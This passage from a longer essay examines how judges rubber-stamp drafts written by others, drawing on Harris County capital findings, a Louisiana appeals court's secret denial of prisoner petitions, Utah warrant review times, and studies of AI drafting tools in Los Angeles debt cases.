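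Steiker and his co-authors found enough paperwork to compare the prosecutors' text with the judge's in 199 sets of findings, 191 of which were contested. The study was possible only because the prosecutors had left copies of their drafts behind.

In 183 of those 191 sets, or 96%, the judge adopted all of the prosecutors' findings word for word. In 167, the judge signed the prosecutors' document with a heading that still called it the State's or respondent's proposal. In the other 16, the judge made only cosmetic changes, such as a new title. Judges recommended against the prisoner in 185 sets and wrote something of their own in two of those. The records confirm only 25 live hearings.

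Judges in Harris County left prosecutors' draft findings unchanged 96% of the time. That does not prove the judges failed to read the drafts, since prosecutors might usually have been right. But the contested sets averaged about 111 findings each. As a rough illustration, a judge who changed one finding in a hundred, at random, would leave a set of that size unchanged only about a third of the time.

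One judge crossed out references to the date of a prison cell search in two of 113 findings, so someone had read at least those two. Steiker and colleagues still put her adoption rate at 100%. The rate measures changes to the text, so it doesn't capture reading that leads to little or no change.

The signing dates are harder to explain. In one case prosecutors filed 105 findings on March 18, 2008, and the judge signed them the next day. In another, the judge signed 169 findings on the day they arrived, although the record included a four-day hearing. A third judge signed the prosecutors' version before the prisoner had filed his own proposals. According to the file, that signature was an error, but she signed the same version again three weeks after he filed them. In the case of a prisoner named Prevost, a new judge signed the prosecutors' 243 findings on the third day of his term. His predecessor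 signed an identical copy two weeks later, after leaving the bench.

Some of these dates may have an innocent explanation, since the records are incomplete and a judge could have received a draft before the clerk stamped it. That would give the judge more time to read, but the prisoner's lawyers might not have known that the judge had the document. A note in the file of Clyde Smith, whom Texas executed in 2006, suggests that this may have happened. In it, a prosecutor asks a clerk not to send a document up to the judge, because the prosecutor will deliver a copy. Smith had claimed that his trial lawyer failed to present evidence of severe childhood abuse. The prosecutors' findings accepted the lawyer's statement that he had discovered nothing unusual.

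Steiker, Marcus and Posel teach in a university clinic on capital punishment and are critical of the practice. They do not estimate how many of the 21,275 proposed findings were wrong, though they say the record plainly contradicts some of them. The study is therefore strong evidence that many judges did little independent work, but weaker evidence of how often independent work would have changed the result.

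The practice extended beyond Texas. The Death Penalty Information Center describes an Alabama case in which the state courts adopted an 89-page order from the attorney general's office one business day after receiving it, without removing the word "proposed" from the title.

Higher courts have criticised copying without forbidding it. Steiker and colleagues cite two Supreme Court cases. In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), the Court discussed when findings written by a party may not deserve the usual deference. In *Jefferson v. Upton* (2010), it criticised word-for-word copying in circumstances that cast doubt on whether the judge had engaged with the facts. This follows Hughes's logic, since deference makes sense only if the judge has engaged with the facts. But a prisoner has to uncover those circumstances, which in Harris County took researchers, students and a search of the clerk's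 warehouse. Meanwhile, federal courts kept deferring to the copied findings.

### Is an AI drafter just a cheaper clerk?

A judge who uses AI can argue that signing a draft written by someone else is not new. Judges have done it for generations, and the law allows it as long as the judge considers the case. By this argument, if a 25-year-old graduate can write the first version, so can a language model that works in seconds.

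The argument is fairly good as a matter of law. In 1936 the U.S. Supreme Court allowed competent subordinates to sift the evidence, but the duty it imposed fell on the person who decides. A judge who reads the important evidence, settles each issue and then has AI write up the result seems to satisfy that duty as well as one who uses a clerk. Whether the comparison holds in practice depends on what clerks do besides producing text.

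An AI system is harder for a judge to supervise than a clerk. A judge picks her clerks and works with them for months, so she learns that one is careless with dates and another is too fond of clever arguments, and she can check their drafts for those faults. She can also learn the habits of an AI system, but the supplier may replace the model without her noticing, and a model that handles a hundred routine cases well may fail in an unexpected way on the next. A clerk can also tell her that something in the file looks wrong. An AI system can do this too if it is designed to, but she can't assume that a file has no problems because the system flagged none.

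The comparison with clerks is weaker for judges who work at a distance from their drafters. A judge who receives memoranda from a large central staff may know no more about the people who wrote them than about a language model. AI might even be the better drafter there, if it finds details such as the date of the last payment more reliably than a tired attorney with four minutes to look. That is a reason to compare error rates, but it doesn't support the claim that AI is like a trusted clerk.

 

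Scale is probably the bigger problem. Human drafting is slow, which limits how many drafts reach the judge. Suppose a clerk needs two days to write a draft and the judge needs an hour to check it properly. Two clerks then produce five drafts a week, which take the judge five hours to check. Checking fifty AI drafts with the same care would take fifty hours. The court would have to leave most of the drafts waiting, find more judges or have the judge read faster, and a court with a backlog will be tempted to choose faster reading.

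A judge who no longer has to write for two days could spend some of that time reading the case file, and might check a draft more thoroughly than before. But prosecutors in Harris County also gave judges finished drafts, and the dates suggest that many judges did not use the time they saved to check them. Those prosecutors had to write every finding, or at least adapt it from an earlier case. AI removes most of that labour, for prosecutors as well as for courts.

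An AI system's errors can also spread further than a clerk's. If a clerk wrongly believes that the four years for suing on a debt run from the date the bank wrote off the balance, one judge's cases go wrong. Another judge's clerk probably counts from the last payment, and eventually a lawyer notices that the two judges treat similar debts differently. If every judge in the building uses the same AI system, all of them may make the same mistake, and their agreement will look like confirmation. An appeal court that uses the same model might also agree.

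Courts have had shared drafters before. A central staff can repeat one misunderstanding in hundreds of memoranda, and in Harris County a single prosecutors' office supplied findings to at least 47 judges. Of the 40 judges whose records Steiker and colleagues could fully establish, 34 had never altered or rejected a finding in a contested case. Having many judges gave prisoners little protection because nearly all of them signed the same office's work. A shared AI system has the advantage that a court can correct a mistake everywhere at once and search old cases for it. But somebody has to find the mistake first, and chambers that share a drafter lose the disagreement that might have exposed it.

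If a date in a draft looks wrong, the judge can ask her clerk where it came from. The clerk can show her the page, or admit to having taken the date from the company's summary. An AI system will also answer, but its explanation is no more reliable than the reasons in its draft, so a judge should open any page it cites before accepting the reference.

In other ways an AI system is easier to examine than a clerk. A court can delete the winning side's briefs and run the request again, a test Rodriguez did not try on his election case. It can also change the date of the last payment and see whether the outcome changes. These tests don't work on a clerk, who can't forget a file and start over. If the court keeps the instructions, the draft and the judge's edits, it also has a far better record of who contributed what than most chambers have ever kept.

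It is less clear whether a losing party could see that record. Frankfurter protected the decider from questions about how he had studied the case and consulted his staff. A judge could argue that her exchanges with an AI system are the modern form of that consultation, and that her instructions reveal her thinking. The losing party could reply that a machine's first draft doesn't record anyone's thinking, and that comparing it with the signed ruling requires no testimony from the judge. That reply is persuasive for the draft but weaker for the instructions, in which a judge may have written down every doubt she had about the case.

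## When a judge's signature becomes a rubber stamp

The Harris County judge who signed 105 findings a day after prosecutors filed them may have read and agreed with every one, or may have signed without reading them. The signed document would look the same either way, so telling which happened requires asking what the judge would have done with a different draft.

### What counts as a rubber stamp

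A judge rubber-stamps a draft if she would have signed it whether or not it was right. Suppose the company in the Los Angeles debt case had sued in time, making the draft judgment in its favour correct. If the judge would still have signed it had the claim been five months late, her signature added nothing to the drafter's work. A rubber-stamped ruling can therefore be correct, and most will be if the drafter is good.

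A judge who checks the date and agrees with the draft issues the same ruling as a judge who signs without checking. Their rulings would have differed only if the date had been wrong, so a reader can't tell from the ruling whether the judge checked.

Careless review falls in between. A judge who skims the papers may notice that the sworn declaration is missing but overlook the date. Her catch rate, the share of wrong drafts she notices and corrects, is low but above zero. It may vary with the kind of mistake. For example, she might catch nearly every wrong sum but almost no wrong dates.

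Deference to a better-informed drafter is harder to classify. A lay magistrate who follows the clerk on a point of law would usually follow wrong advice too, so on that point the approval is a rubber stamp. Deferring may still be sensible, as it often was for the lay judges of earlier centuries, depending on the evidence about the drafter and whether the signer would stop relying on the drafter if that evidence got worse. A judge has such evidence if someone tested the AI system on a thousand of the court's old cases, but almost none if the judge trusts it because its drafts read well. Even when the trust is well founded, the drafter is still deciding the case, which Chief Justice Hughes would not have accepted from the Secretary of Agriculture.

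A judge can also work hard on a draft and still rubber-stamp it. She could have spent three hours on either version of the German faculty's inheritance opinion and signed whichever one she was given. A judge who decides only the outcome in advance may accept any reasons that lead to it, and she has then rubber-stamped the reasons.

### Why the acceptance rate cannot settle it

Courts can easily count how many drafts their judges sign without substantive changes. The table shows three imaginary courts that each receive 1,000 drafts and sign 980. Judges in the third court pick the 20 drafts they refuse at random.

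| | Wrong drafts | Wrong drafts refused | Catch rate | Wrong rulings signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good drafter, careful judges | 20 | 20 | 100% | 0 |
| Weaker drafter, careless judges | 100 | 20 | 20% | 80 |
| Weaker drafter, random refusals | 100 | about 2 | about 2% | about 98 |

A 98% acceptance rate doesn't show how well judges catch errors in AI drafts. Assuming judges never refuse a correct draft, they will accept 98% of drafts whether 2% contain errors and they catch all of them, or 10% contain errors and they catch only a fifth. To find out which is happening, somebody has to decide a batch of the cases again without relying on the first answer, and courts seldom do that. Appeals are a poor substitute because they reach only the cases in which a loser has the means to complain.

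The acceptance rate becomes even less informative as drafters improve. If five drafts in 1,000 are wrong, a perfect reviewer signs 99.5% of all drafts and a judge who reads nothing signs 100%.

### How free drafts change a judge's year

Suppose a judge has 1,600 working hours a year for her cases and spends three hours on each, one reading and two writing. She closes about 533 cases a year. If an AI system writes the drafts and this takes none of her time, she could still close 533 cases and spend three hours reading for each. She could also close 1,600 cases with an hour's reading for each, as before, or 3,200 with half an hour.

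Whoever sets the target chooses among these numbers. A legislature that funds judges by the number of cases they close will tend to choose 3,200. The judge might prefer 533, but she rarely controls how many cases arrive, and claimants may file more cases when their lawyers also have free AI drafts.

A high target also means that rejecting drafts cuts into the time a judge has for reading. Suppose she has to write her own ruling whenever she rejects a draft, and each ruling takes two hours. At 3,200 cases a year, rejecting 2% of drafts would take 128 hours and cut her reading time from 30 minutes a case to under 28. If 10% of the drafts were bad and she rejected them all, she would have 18 minutes a case. The more bad drafts she has to reject, the less time she has to check each one. The AI system could write the replacements too, which would save most of those hours, but she would have to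 check them as well.

### The Louisiana court that stopped reading petitions

Rubber-stamping has causes other than a heavy caseload. Louisiana's Fifth Circuit Court of Appeal is a state court in a suburb of New Orleans, separate from the federal court that reviewed Rodriguez's election ruling. Its cases included petitions from prisoners who could no longer get a free lawyer and represented themselves, or filed *pro se*. State law required three judges to review each petition.

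According to ProPublica, Judge Edward Dufresne proposed at the judges' monthly meeting in 1994 that panels stop ruling on these petitions unless they were "special or unusual", and that he oversee the rest himself. The minutes cover the proposal in two sentences, between a debate about computers and a discussion about renting a copier. In practice, staff director Jerrold Peterson handled the petitions. He wrote 15 stock rulings for his assistant to cut and paste, most of them one or two sentences long and vague enough to fit many claims. A couple were labeled "grants", but they did little more than let prisoners see their trial transcripts. The rulings were issued under the names of three judges on a "pro se committee".

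Dufresne's law clerk told ProPublica that assembling panels for hundreds of petitions had become cumbersome. But in the year before the meeting, the court had received only 235 petitions from prisoners without lawyers, the fewest of Louisiana's five appeal courts. If it had eight judges then, as it did in 2007, each would have read fewer than two a week. Another former clerk explained more convincingly that the judges "never planned to give any of these people any relief".

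Over 12 years the court disposed of at least 5,000 petitions in this way. Louisiana courts generally charged $50 for a petition, which the parish where the prisoner was convicted usually paid, but by 1999 the Fifth Circuit was charging $300. It collected at least $1.7 million, which former employees said the judges spent on office furnishings, travel allowances and other perks.

In May 2007 the judges fired Peterson for steering a case towards a defendant whose lawyer was his lover. Two days later he killed himself in his office. He had written a letter to the judges, the state commission on judicial misconduct and the *Times-Picayune*. In the letter, quoted in The Marshall Project's *His Appeal in Louisiana Was a Sham Proceeding*, he said that he had prepared every ruling and that a judge had signed each one "without so much as a glance at the application".

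The 1994 minutes, the stock rulings and the former clerks who spoke to ProPublica all support the letter, which would be weak evidence by itself because the judges had just dismissed the man who wrote it. The court also changed its practice within months and began sending the petitions to three judges chosen at random, but nobody told the prisoners. The misconduct commission's inquiry stayed secret, and no judge faced discipline.

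The prisoners found out because Peterson had given copies of the minutes and the stock rulings to Karla Baker, the defence lawyer in the case he had tried to influence. She took them to the state penitentiary at Angola. Within three months, 299 prisoners had asked the Louisiana Supreme Court for help, and another 155 followed. The justices sent the petitions back to the Fifth Circuit. Their order in *State ex rel. Codrington v. State* (2008), for instance, transferred one prisoner's case in a single sentence, under procedures the Fifth Circuit had itself adopted a month earlier. Justice Weimer, who dissented, wanted judges from other appeal courts to do the work. The majority did not want to burden those courts, or to spend $200,000 on retired judges.

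New panels that excluded the judges named on the old rulings spent three years reviewing the 454 prisoners' petitions. They found that the stock denials had been correct, apart from a dozen procedural mistakes. The Marshall Project reports that no petitioner got any relief.

That result could mean that nearly all the petitions were hopeless, as many such petitions are, but at least one of the confirmed denials concerned an innocent man. Nathan Brown, who was serving 25 years for attempted aggravated rape, complained in his petition that his lawyer had never insisted on a DNA test. The court rubber-stamped the first denial within a week. The second review may have involved a real decision, but the judges wrongly denied his claim again, holding that leaving out DNA evidence was a matter of "trial strategy". A test later identified another man, and Brown went free in 2014 after nearly 17 years.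 ProPublica counts at least five exonerations among people whose claims the court denied in the Peterson years, and The Marshall Project counts at least eight.

Another of the 454, Louie Schexnayder, was serving life for murder and had petitioned the court 11 times. A 1996 federal law requires federal judges to defer to state rulings in all but the narrowest circumstances. In his *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2019), a request that the U.S. Supreme Court hear his case, he asked whether that deference extends to rulings made under a secret policy of denying petitions without judicial review. The justices declined to hear him. In a statement attached to *Louie M. Schexnayder, Jr. v. Darrel Vannoy, Warden* (9 December 2019), Justice Sonia Sotomayor explained that she did not dissent because he had not raised the point clearly in the lower courts. But she wrote that the second review raised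 "serious due process concerns", and that she expected lower federal courts to examine the question once someone raised it properly. ProPublica doubts that they will get the chance, because the 454 prisoners have used up their appeals.

### What would have exposed it sooner

People could not have learned much from the number of denials. Honest courts also reject most petitions from prisoners without lawyers, so a denial rate near 100% would have surprised few people.

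The speed of the rulings was a clearer sign. Prisoners at Angola had noticed that the Fifth Circuit answered within days, while the other appeal courts took months, and that the wording never varied except for names and dates. Each prisoner saw only his own denials and those of the people around him, but anyone who had compared a year's rulings would have found the 15 texts in an afternoon. The parishes were paying six times the usual fee, so they had reason to ask what they were getting for it.

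Nobody with influence had much reason to look into the practice, because the prosecution was winning and the prisoners had no lawyers. The staff who knew kept quiet, although one former clerk acknowledged to ProPublica having known the practice was unconstitutional and said, "Everyone knew about it." In an ordinary lawsuit, a well-funded losing party might have complained within a year.

An AI drafter would remove the clue that was easiest to find, because it could answer each prisoner's claims in fresh words, with page references. The clerk's office could then send the ruling out six weeks later. Brown had wondered why his one-sentence denial was so vague, but three fluent pages about trial strategy might have persuaded him that a judge had read his petition. The remaining evidence of whether a judge had read it would be a record of who opened the file and for how long, or a second decision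 by someone who had not seen the first.

### Three minutes for a search warrant

Utah's electronic warrant system records to the second when a judge opens an application and when she decides. A police officer who wants to search a home or a phone fills in a form with a sworn statement, called an affidavit, of the facts that justify the search. If the judge on duty approves, she sends back a warrant that mostly reuses the officer's text.

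De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025), in *Unwarranted Warrants?*, analysed 33,465 warrant applications that nearly 120 judges handled between March 2017 and January 2020. Excluding those that officers withdrew, judges approved 93% at the first attempt and 98% in the end. The median review took 3 minutes 3 seconds, and about one in ten took a minute or less. Approvals took a median of 2 minutes 50 seconds and denials 6 minutes 54 seconds, which fits the idea that signing is the easier choice for a busy judge. Removing drink-driving cases, which are quick and repetitive, raised the median for approvals by only 21 seconds.

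Officers were also submitting more applications, about 27 a day in 2017 and 42 a day in January 2020. De Figueiredo and colleagues attribute the increase partly to electronic forms, which made applying easier. The judge on duty also had to handle arrest warrants, protective orders and bail decisions.

The Utah courts dispute the findings. They said in a statement to KSL NewsRadio that they had pointed out inaccuracies in the data almost a year before publication, and that their own figures show an average of about 12 minutes (*Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions*, 2026). The quoted statement does not identify the inaccuracies. The courts' average could be correct without contradicting the researchers' median, because a few applications left open for hours pull an average up. In the researchers' data, the average was about nine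 minutes even after they removed the most extreme cases.

A typical three-minute review is also less damning than it sounds, because it leaves time to read the facts, though little time to think about them. The median approved affidavit has 979 words, which an average adult would need about four minutes to read, but roughly half of that is standard wording and the officer's qualifications. The facts come to a median of 465 words, or about two minutes' reading.

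The most extreme cases are much harder to defend. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a no-knock night-time raid based on an affidavit with nearly 2,700 words of dense facts. Reading it all in that time would have required a speed of about 3,500 words a minute. Unless the judge already knew the case, this is close to proof that the judge didn't read the whole affidavit, though it doesn't prove that the raid was unjustified.

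Judges reviewing warrants seem to have spent somewhat more time on longer affidavits. When the researchers allowed for the type of case, the judge and the time of day, an extra 600 words went with about an extra minute of review. Before those adjustments, the correlation between length and review time was close to zero, at 0.069. De Figueiredo told UConn Today in *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform* (2026) that this weak link suggests "a perfunctory reading".

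A short review limits which mistakes a judge can catch. One judge took 39 seconds to approve a warrant to seize "[a] rose gold iPhone with a clear case and broken screen protector". The warrant didn't name the phone's owner or say where it was, so on its face it let police take any phone that matched. The mistake was probably harmless, but it was in the first thing the judge should have read. Research attorneys in Los Angeles, who have four minutes for 55 pages, are limited in the same way.

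A long review time proves less than a short one, because the clock in Utah runs while the application is open, even if the judge is doing something else. Even careful reading can't catch some errors. De Figueiredo and colleagues begin with the case of Breonna Taylor, whom Louisville police shot dead during a raid in March 2020. Investigators later found that officers had lied to get the warrant, which the judge could not have known from the affidavit. But the affidavit also gave little or no reason for entering without knocking, and a careful reader could have noticed that. The judge reportedly signed five such warrants in 12 minutes.

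De Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that Utah's judges are not pure rubber stamps, because they refuse some warrant applications and differ widely in how many they refuse. Within a single district, some judges approved nearly everything while others approved less than 80%. If those judges saw similar applications, some must have been signing bad warrants or refusing good ones. The applications may not have been similar, because officers admitted they sometimes waited for a more favourable judge to come on duty. But waiting would probably have sent weaker applications to the lenient judges, which makes their high approval rates look worse.

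Even this much data is not enough to calculate what share of bad applications the judges caught. The researchers read 231 randomly chosen approved warrants and found several with very thin grounds, but they did not estimate a rate of wrongful approval. They could not read the refused applications, because the state deletes them within months. Assuming every refusal was justified, the judges caught about 88% of bad applications at the first attempt if one approved warrant in a hundred was bad, and about 27% if one in five was.

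When earlier figures from the same system came out, The Salt Lake Tribune (2019) reported a proposal to make judges explain in writing why they had signed. A judge who has to name the fact that convinced her must at least find it. But if an AI system drafted the explanation too, she could sign it without finding that fact herself.

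## How a finished draft affects the judge who reads it

A judge who has to explain a decision herself must look for the facts that support it. A finished draft already contains the facts, reasons and outcome, so she no longer has to search for them. It may lead her towards its conclusion even when the conclusion is wrong. She may also trust it because it came from a machine, mistake good prose for careful work, or never look for a fact it leaves out. Researchers have studied some of these effects in judges setting sentences or bail, and others only in different professions. They have hardly tested any of them with draft rulings.

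### The pull of a proposed outcome

Psychologists mostly test anchoring in judges with invented sentencing cases. Every judge reads the same file, but each group first sees a different number that has nothing to do with the merits. Oxera (2020), an economics consultancy, describes experiments in which sentences moved towards the anchor whether it came from a piece of journalism or a throw of dice.

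If a throw of dice can lengthen a criminal sentence, a reasoned draft can presumably influence a judge more. But she has good reason to give some weight to a drafter that is usually right, whereas she should ignore dice. Criminal sentences are also numbers, which a judge can shift by a few months without noticing, while whether the company sued the Los Angeles cardholder too late is a yes-or-no question. An anchor may affect her answer to that question less than it would affect an award of damages or her view of how much weight a witness deserves.

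The timing of the suggestion seems to matter. In two experiments, participants judged a series of defendants with a simulated AI assistant. Wrong advice made them less accurate, particularly if they saw it before forming their own view. This is a reason for judges to decide before they ask for a draft. A judge who sees the draft first could at least look for reasons against it. Car experts who did something similar when valuing a car relied less on the anchor. That result gives some support to the German professors' habit of setting out the opposing arguments.

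### Deferring to a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a suggestion without enough checking because it comes from a machine, whereas anchoring can happen whoever supplies the first answer. In an early flight-simulator experiment, 75% of pilots using an automated checklist followed its mistaken recommendation to shut down the engine that was not on fire. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake.

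Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) isolated the effect of the source more cleanly in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*. They asked education experts to revise a deliberately wrong score on identical student work, telling some that a person had given the score and others that an AI system had. When the score was too harsh, the error left after revision was 22% larger among experts who were told it came from AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts abandoned a correct answer for wrong AI advice in 7% of cases. Time pressure also seems to matter, since their estimates moved closer to the AI's when they had less time.

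The best evidence on how machine output influences judges comes from risk scores. American judges who set bail or sentences often receive a score that predicts whether the defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the research in *Man and Machine* and concluded that these scores have had "at most modest effects" on decisions, partly because judges often override them.

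This is only partly reassuring, because the scores aren't very good and judges have reason to doubt them. For six common pretrial tools, the review cites accuracy measures between 0.64 and 0.73. Roughly, this means that if one of two defendants will reoffend and the other won't, the tool ranks the one who will reoffend as riskier 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A judge who comes to see an AI drafter as right 98% of the time has much less reason to resist it.

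Overriding a score also adds little work, because the judge was going to make and explain a decision anyway. But if she rejects a draft ruling, she may have to write another one. The risk-score studies therefore probably understate how strongly a draft would influence her, though nobody can say by how much. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi left document drafting out of their review.

A judge who overrides the machine does not necessarily improve the decision. Axios' *In AI we trust — too much* (2019) describes a working paper by Alex Albright on bail in Kentucky. Judges there were more likely to set harsher conditions than the algorithm recommended if the defendant was Black rather than white. A court that counted overrides as a sign of independent judgment would have included these harsher decisions in its count.

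### Good prose and missing facts

When a clerk doesn't understand a case, the draft is often muddled, so the judge knows to check it more closely. A language model writes fluently even when its search missed the right page, so the judge doesn't get that warning.

Polished reasons can hide what drove the outcome, even when a judge wrote them. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, gave serving Chinese judges cases containing facts that should not have affected the result. The facts did affect it, and judges could use a range of legal techniques to justify the biased decision without revealing the real reason. Liu and Li studied people who write reasons, but Worledge and colleagues cite several studies of people who read them. In those studies, free-form explanations made users more likely to accept a wrong AI recommendation. Explanations that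 pointed to evidence the user could check sometimes reduced the problem. None of these studies of readers tested judges.

Checking can also fail when the draft omits something. Suppose the company's sworn declaration dates the cardholder's last payment to December 2022, but a scanned statement 30 pages later shows it was in January 2021. The draft quotes the declaration accurately and leaves out the statement. A judge who looks up the quotation will find it and sign a judgment on a claim filed five months too late. Looking up citations exposes invented facts, but to find the missing statement she would have to read the file as if she had no draft.

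Dominguez Braswell (2026), an American judge, writes that every ruling rests on many "micro-judgments" about framing and assumptions, and warns that badly designed or badly used AI can hide them. Choosing which of two dates to mention would be one such judgment. She draws on her knowledge of the work rather than on an experiment, and no one seems to have measured how often judges miss facts that a draft leaves out.

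In an experiment with 206 law students, described in *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2025) gave some students AI summaries of legal complaints and others the complaints themselves with AI highlighting. According to Worledge and colleagues, highlighting cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither time nor quality. Highlighting should also make omissions easier to catch, because the reader still has the whole page in view and may notice what the software passed over, though the experiment didn't study this.

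### Is writing a test of the decision?

English judges assumed that having to give reasons concentrates the mind. Oldfather (2008), in *Writing, Cognition, and the Nature of the Judicial Function*, compared beliefs of this kind with psychological research. The case against delegating the writing has three premises and a conclusion:

1. When judges write out their reasons, they sometimes find that they cannot justify the outcome they had in mind, and they change it.
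2. These changes usually make the decision better.
3. Reading and correcting someone else's reasons exposes fewer of these problems than writing one's own.
4. So a judge who delegates the writing loses a check on her decision.

The main evidence that writing changes judges' minds comes from their own accounts. Oldfather quotes Alvin Rubin, a federal appeals judge, on opinions that "won't write". Richard Posner, another appeals judge, said that reasoning which seems sound in the head may look "half-baked when written down". These accounts have an obvious weakness, because the few opinions that wouldn't write will be more memorable to judges than the many that did.

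Experiments give some support to the idea that writing out reasons before deciding can affect a judge's decision. Zhuang Liu, who studies Chinese courts, asked 81 judges there whether a poor defendant should pay full compensation for the harm he had caused. Of the 37 who wrote their reasons before deciding, 24 ordered full compensation, compared with 14 of the 44 who decided before writing. The judges who wrote first were also less confident in their decisions. The order evidently mattered, but the case had no correct answer, so the results don't show which group decided better.

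In *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, Liu (2018) asked judges to decide whether a defendant had acted in self-defence. Some of them read a description implying that he was a corrupt official, which they should have ignored. Judges who decided without first writing their reasons treated the apparently corrupt defendant more harshly, while those who wrote their reasons first were significantly less affected. In an earlier version of the research, Liu also tested the effect of a previous conviction, which the law tells judges to consider, and writing reasons did not weaken its influence. Writing therefore seems to have reduced the influence of an irrelevant fact without making judges disregard a relevant one.

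A forced pause before deciding worked about as well as writing, so the benefit may come mostly from having to stop and think. If so, a judge who starts from a finished draft might still get that benefit by pausing before she decides, provided her caseload gives her time.

Oldfather's main contribution was to show that writing can also make decisions worse. In the experiments he reviews, people who had to describe their thinking solved fewer puzzles that depended on sudden insight, and people who had to explain their ratings of strawberry jams agreed less with the experts. In two other studies, people who justified their answers in writing matched stories by surface resemblance and missed deeper similarities. That last result should worry lawyers, because much of their work is deciding which earlier case resembles the present one.

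He infers that writing helps most when a judge is applying rules to facts that she can easily put into words. It may do harm when she has to weigh many details that are hard to describe, such as a witness's manner. For those decisions, he suggests that judges list what they considered without trying to explain exactly how they balanced it. He also calls the research on writing "exceptionally thin". His article supports the claim that writing usually improves a decision, except in some of the factual disputes that fill trial courts.

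Whether reading is a weaker test than writing matters most for AI drafts, but there is little evidence on it. Oldfather suspected it is but left the question open. Liu tested something close to it in a third study, where judges delegated the writing of reasons, much as they would to a law clerk, and found that delegation reinforced their biases.

That result suggests a risk for judges who decide first and then have AI write the ruling. Rodriguez, who sometimes works this way, told Minnesota Lawyer (2026) that he does his own preparation and that AI is "just an extra set of eyes". Deciding first protects a judge from anchoring on the AI's answer. But if her first impression is wrong, the AI will turn it into a finished legal argument, and she may take the quality of that argument as confirmation that she was right.

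Liu and Li (2024) looked for this effect with AI. They studied a court in Shenzhen, in southern China, where judges choose the outcome, a language model writes the reasons and the judges revise them. They expected this sequence to amplify errors by reinforcing what the judges already believed, but their experiment with real judges gave "mixed evidence". The idea that delegation hardens a judge's bias has support from one study and only partial support from the nearest AI equivalent.

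No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have given judges complete draft rulings, some of them wrong, and counted how many errors the judges caught. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a large trial in Pakistan that randomised judges' access to an AI assistant, but not the drafts they received.

### Judges who already edit more than they write

One objection is that many judges stopped writing first drafts long ago. New cases in the American federal appeals courts rose from 3,899 in 1960 to 60,661 in 2003, and most judges there became editors of their clerks' drafts. Oldfather quotes Posner's remark that many appellate judges have never written an opinion. English judges traditionally gave their reasons aloud, with little preparation. If courts have been legitimate without judges who write, it is hard to see what is lost when an AI writes the draft.

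Oldfather concludes that courts may already have lost something without measuring it, and he treats his argument as a further reason to be sceptical of how judicial practice has changed. The Harris County findings suggest that a practice isn't harmless just because it is old.

A clerk's draft differs from a language model's because a person still does the writing and can discover in the process that the reasoning fails. Suppose a judge decides for the landlord and asks her clerk to write the opinion. While writing, the clerk realises that the lease doesn't support the result and tells the judge, so she learns of the problem without having written the opinion herself. A language model given the same instruction will usually produce a respectable opinion for the landlord without raising the problem.

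A court might restore some of the lost test by having the system draft a ruling for each side, so the judge can compare them.

This argument is also weaker in cases like the cardholder's, which depend on whether someone finds a date. For courts that handle many such cases, the useful questions are how often staff miss the decisive fact and whether AI helps them find it.

### What the Los Angeles court missed

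Worledge and colleagues answered the first of those questions by auditing 188 default judgments that the Los Angeles court granted to debt buyers in cases filed in 2023 and 2024. They worked out guidelines with the court's judges and research attorneys, then had three trained law students check each case independently and took the majority view.

In 4% of the cases, the court should have refused judgment altogether, for instance because the claim was too late or essential evidence was missing. In 10%, it should have reduced the amount. In 32%, it should have required the company to amend its papers first. Many of the faults in this last group were technical, such as an address without proper support, and the company could probably have fixed them. The court handles up to 30,000 of these requests a year, so the 4% rate would mean about 1,200 judgments a year against people who should not have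 had one on the papers filed.

The audit also gives a rough idea of how often the court caught serious defects. The researchers drew 92 cases, by their later count, from requests for judgment, and six had defects serious enough to block judgment. The court refused none of the 92 on any of the grounds in the audit. Six cases are too few for a precise estimate, but a court that caught most serious defects would be unlikely to miss all six.

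Two reviewers in the audit agreed in only 88% of cases on whether the company had proved the last payment date and sued in time, so the researchers added a third. Some of the court's apparent mistakes may be points on which careful people disagree.

The students in the audit took an average of 14.1 minutes per case, against about four for the court's staff. For 30,000 requests a year, that is 7,050 hours instead of 2,000. The extra 5,050 hours would require about three more full-time attorneys, if each has 1,600 hours a year for the work. Slower review wouldn't catch quite all 1,200 bad judgments, but if it did, each one caught would take a little over four extra hours of an attorney's time. The added staff would be a real expense for a court but a possible one, so AI isn't necessarily the only way to improve these checks.

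### The same files with and without AI

To test whether AI helps, Worledge and colleagues recruited 66 law students and trained them for 80 minutes with a research attorney from the court. They randomly assigned each student to work alone or with their tool, the Default Assistant, and gave everyone 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. Both groups answered the same checklist of legal requirements. Students with the tool also saw a recommendation of "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" for each item, a short explanation, and quotations they could open in the original file.

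With the tool, students' accuracy on the average requirement rose by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88% to 94%, and they took 25.9% less time. The largest gains came where they had to search many pages. On the last payment date and the four-year limit, accuracy rose from 78% to 88%, and students took 34% less time.

The tool saved 12.8 seconds per requirement. A case with seven requirements would take roughly 5.8 minutes without the tool and 4.3 minutes with it. The second figure is close to what the court's attorneys spend now, so if they saw the same gain, the court could have better checks for about the same number of hours.

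Most requirements were satisfied, so an average over all of them doesn't show how students did on the ones that weren't. The table separates the reviews that involved a defect from those that didn't.

| What the defect should have led to | Reviews with the defect | Caught without AI | Caught with AI | Sound cases accepted without AI | Sound cases accepted with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of judgment | 11 | 73% | 82% | 82% | 91% |
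| A smaller judgment | 18 | 61% | 94% | 93% | 91% |
| Amended papers | 44 | 86% | 89% | 69% | 82% |

The first row covers only 11 reviews, so the rise from 73% to 82% is a single extra catch. The improvement in the second row is much larger, but Worledge and colleagues caution that it depends on one or two cases, presumably because several students reviewed the same ones. Much of the overall gain came from students no longer objecting to papers that were in order, which benefits debt companies at least as much as cardholders.

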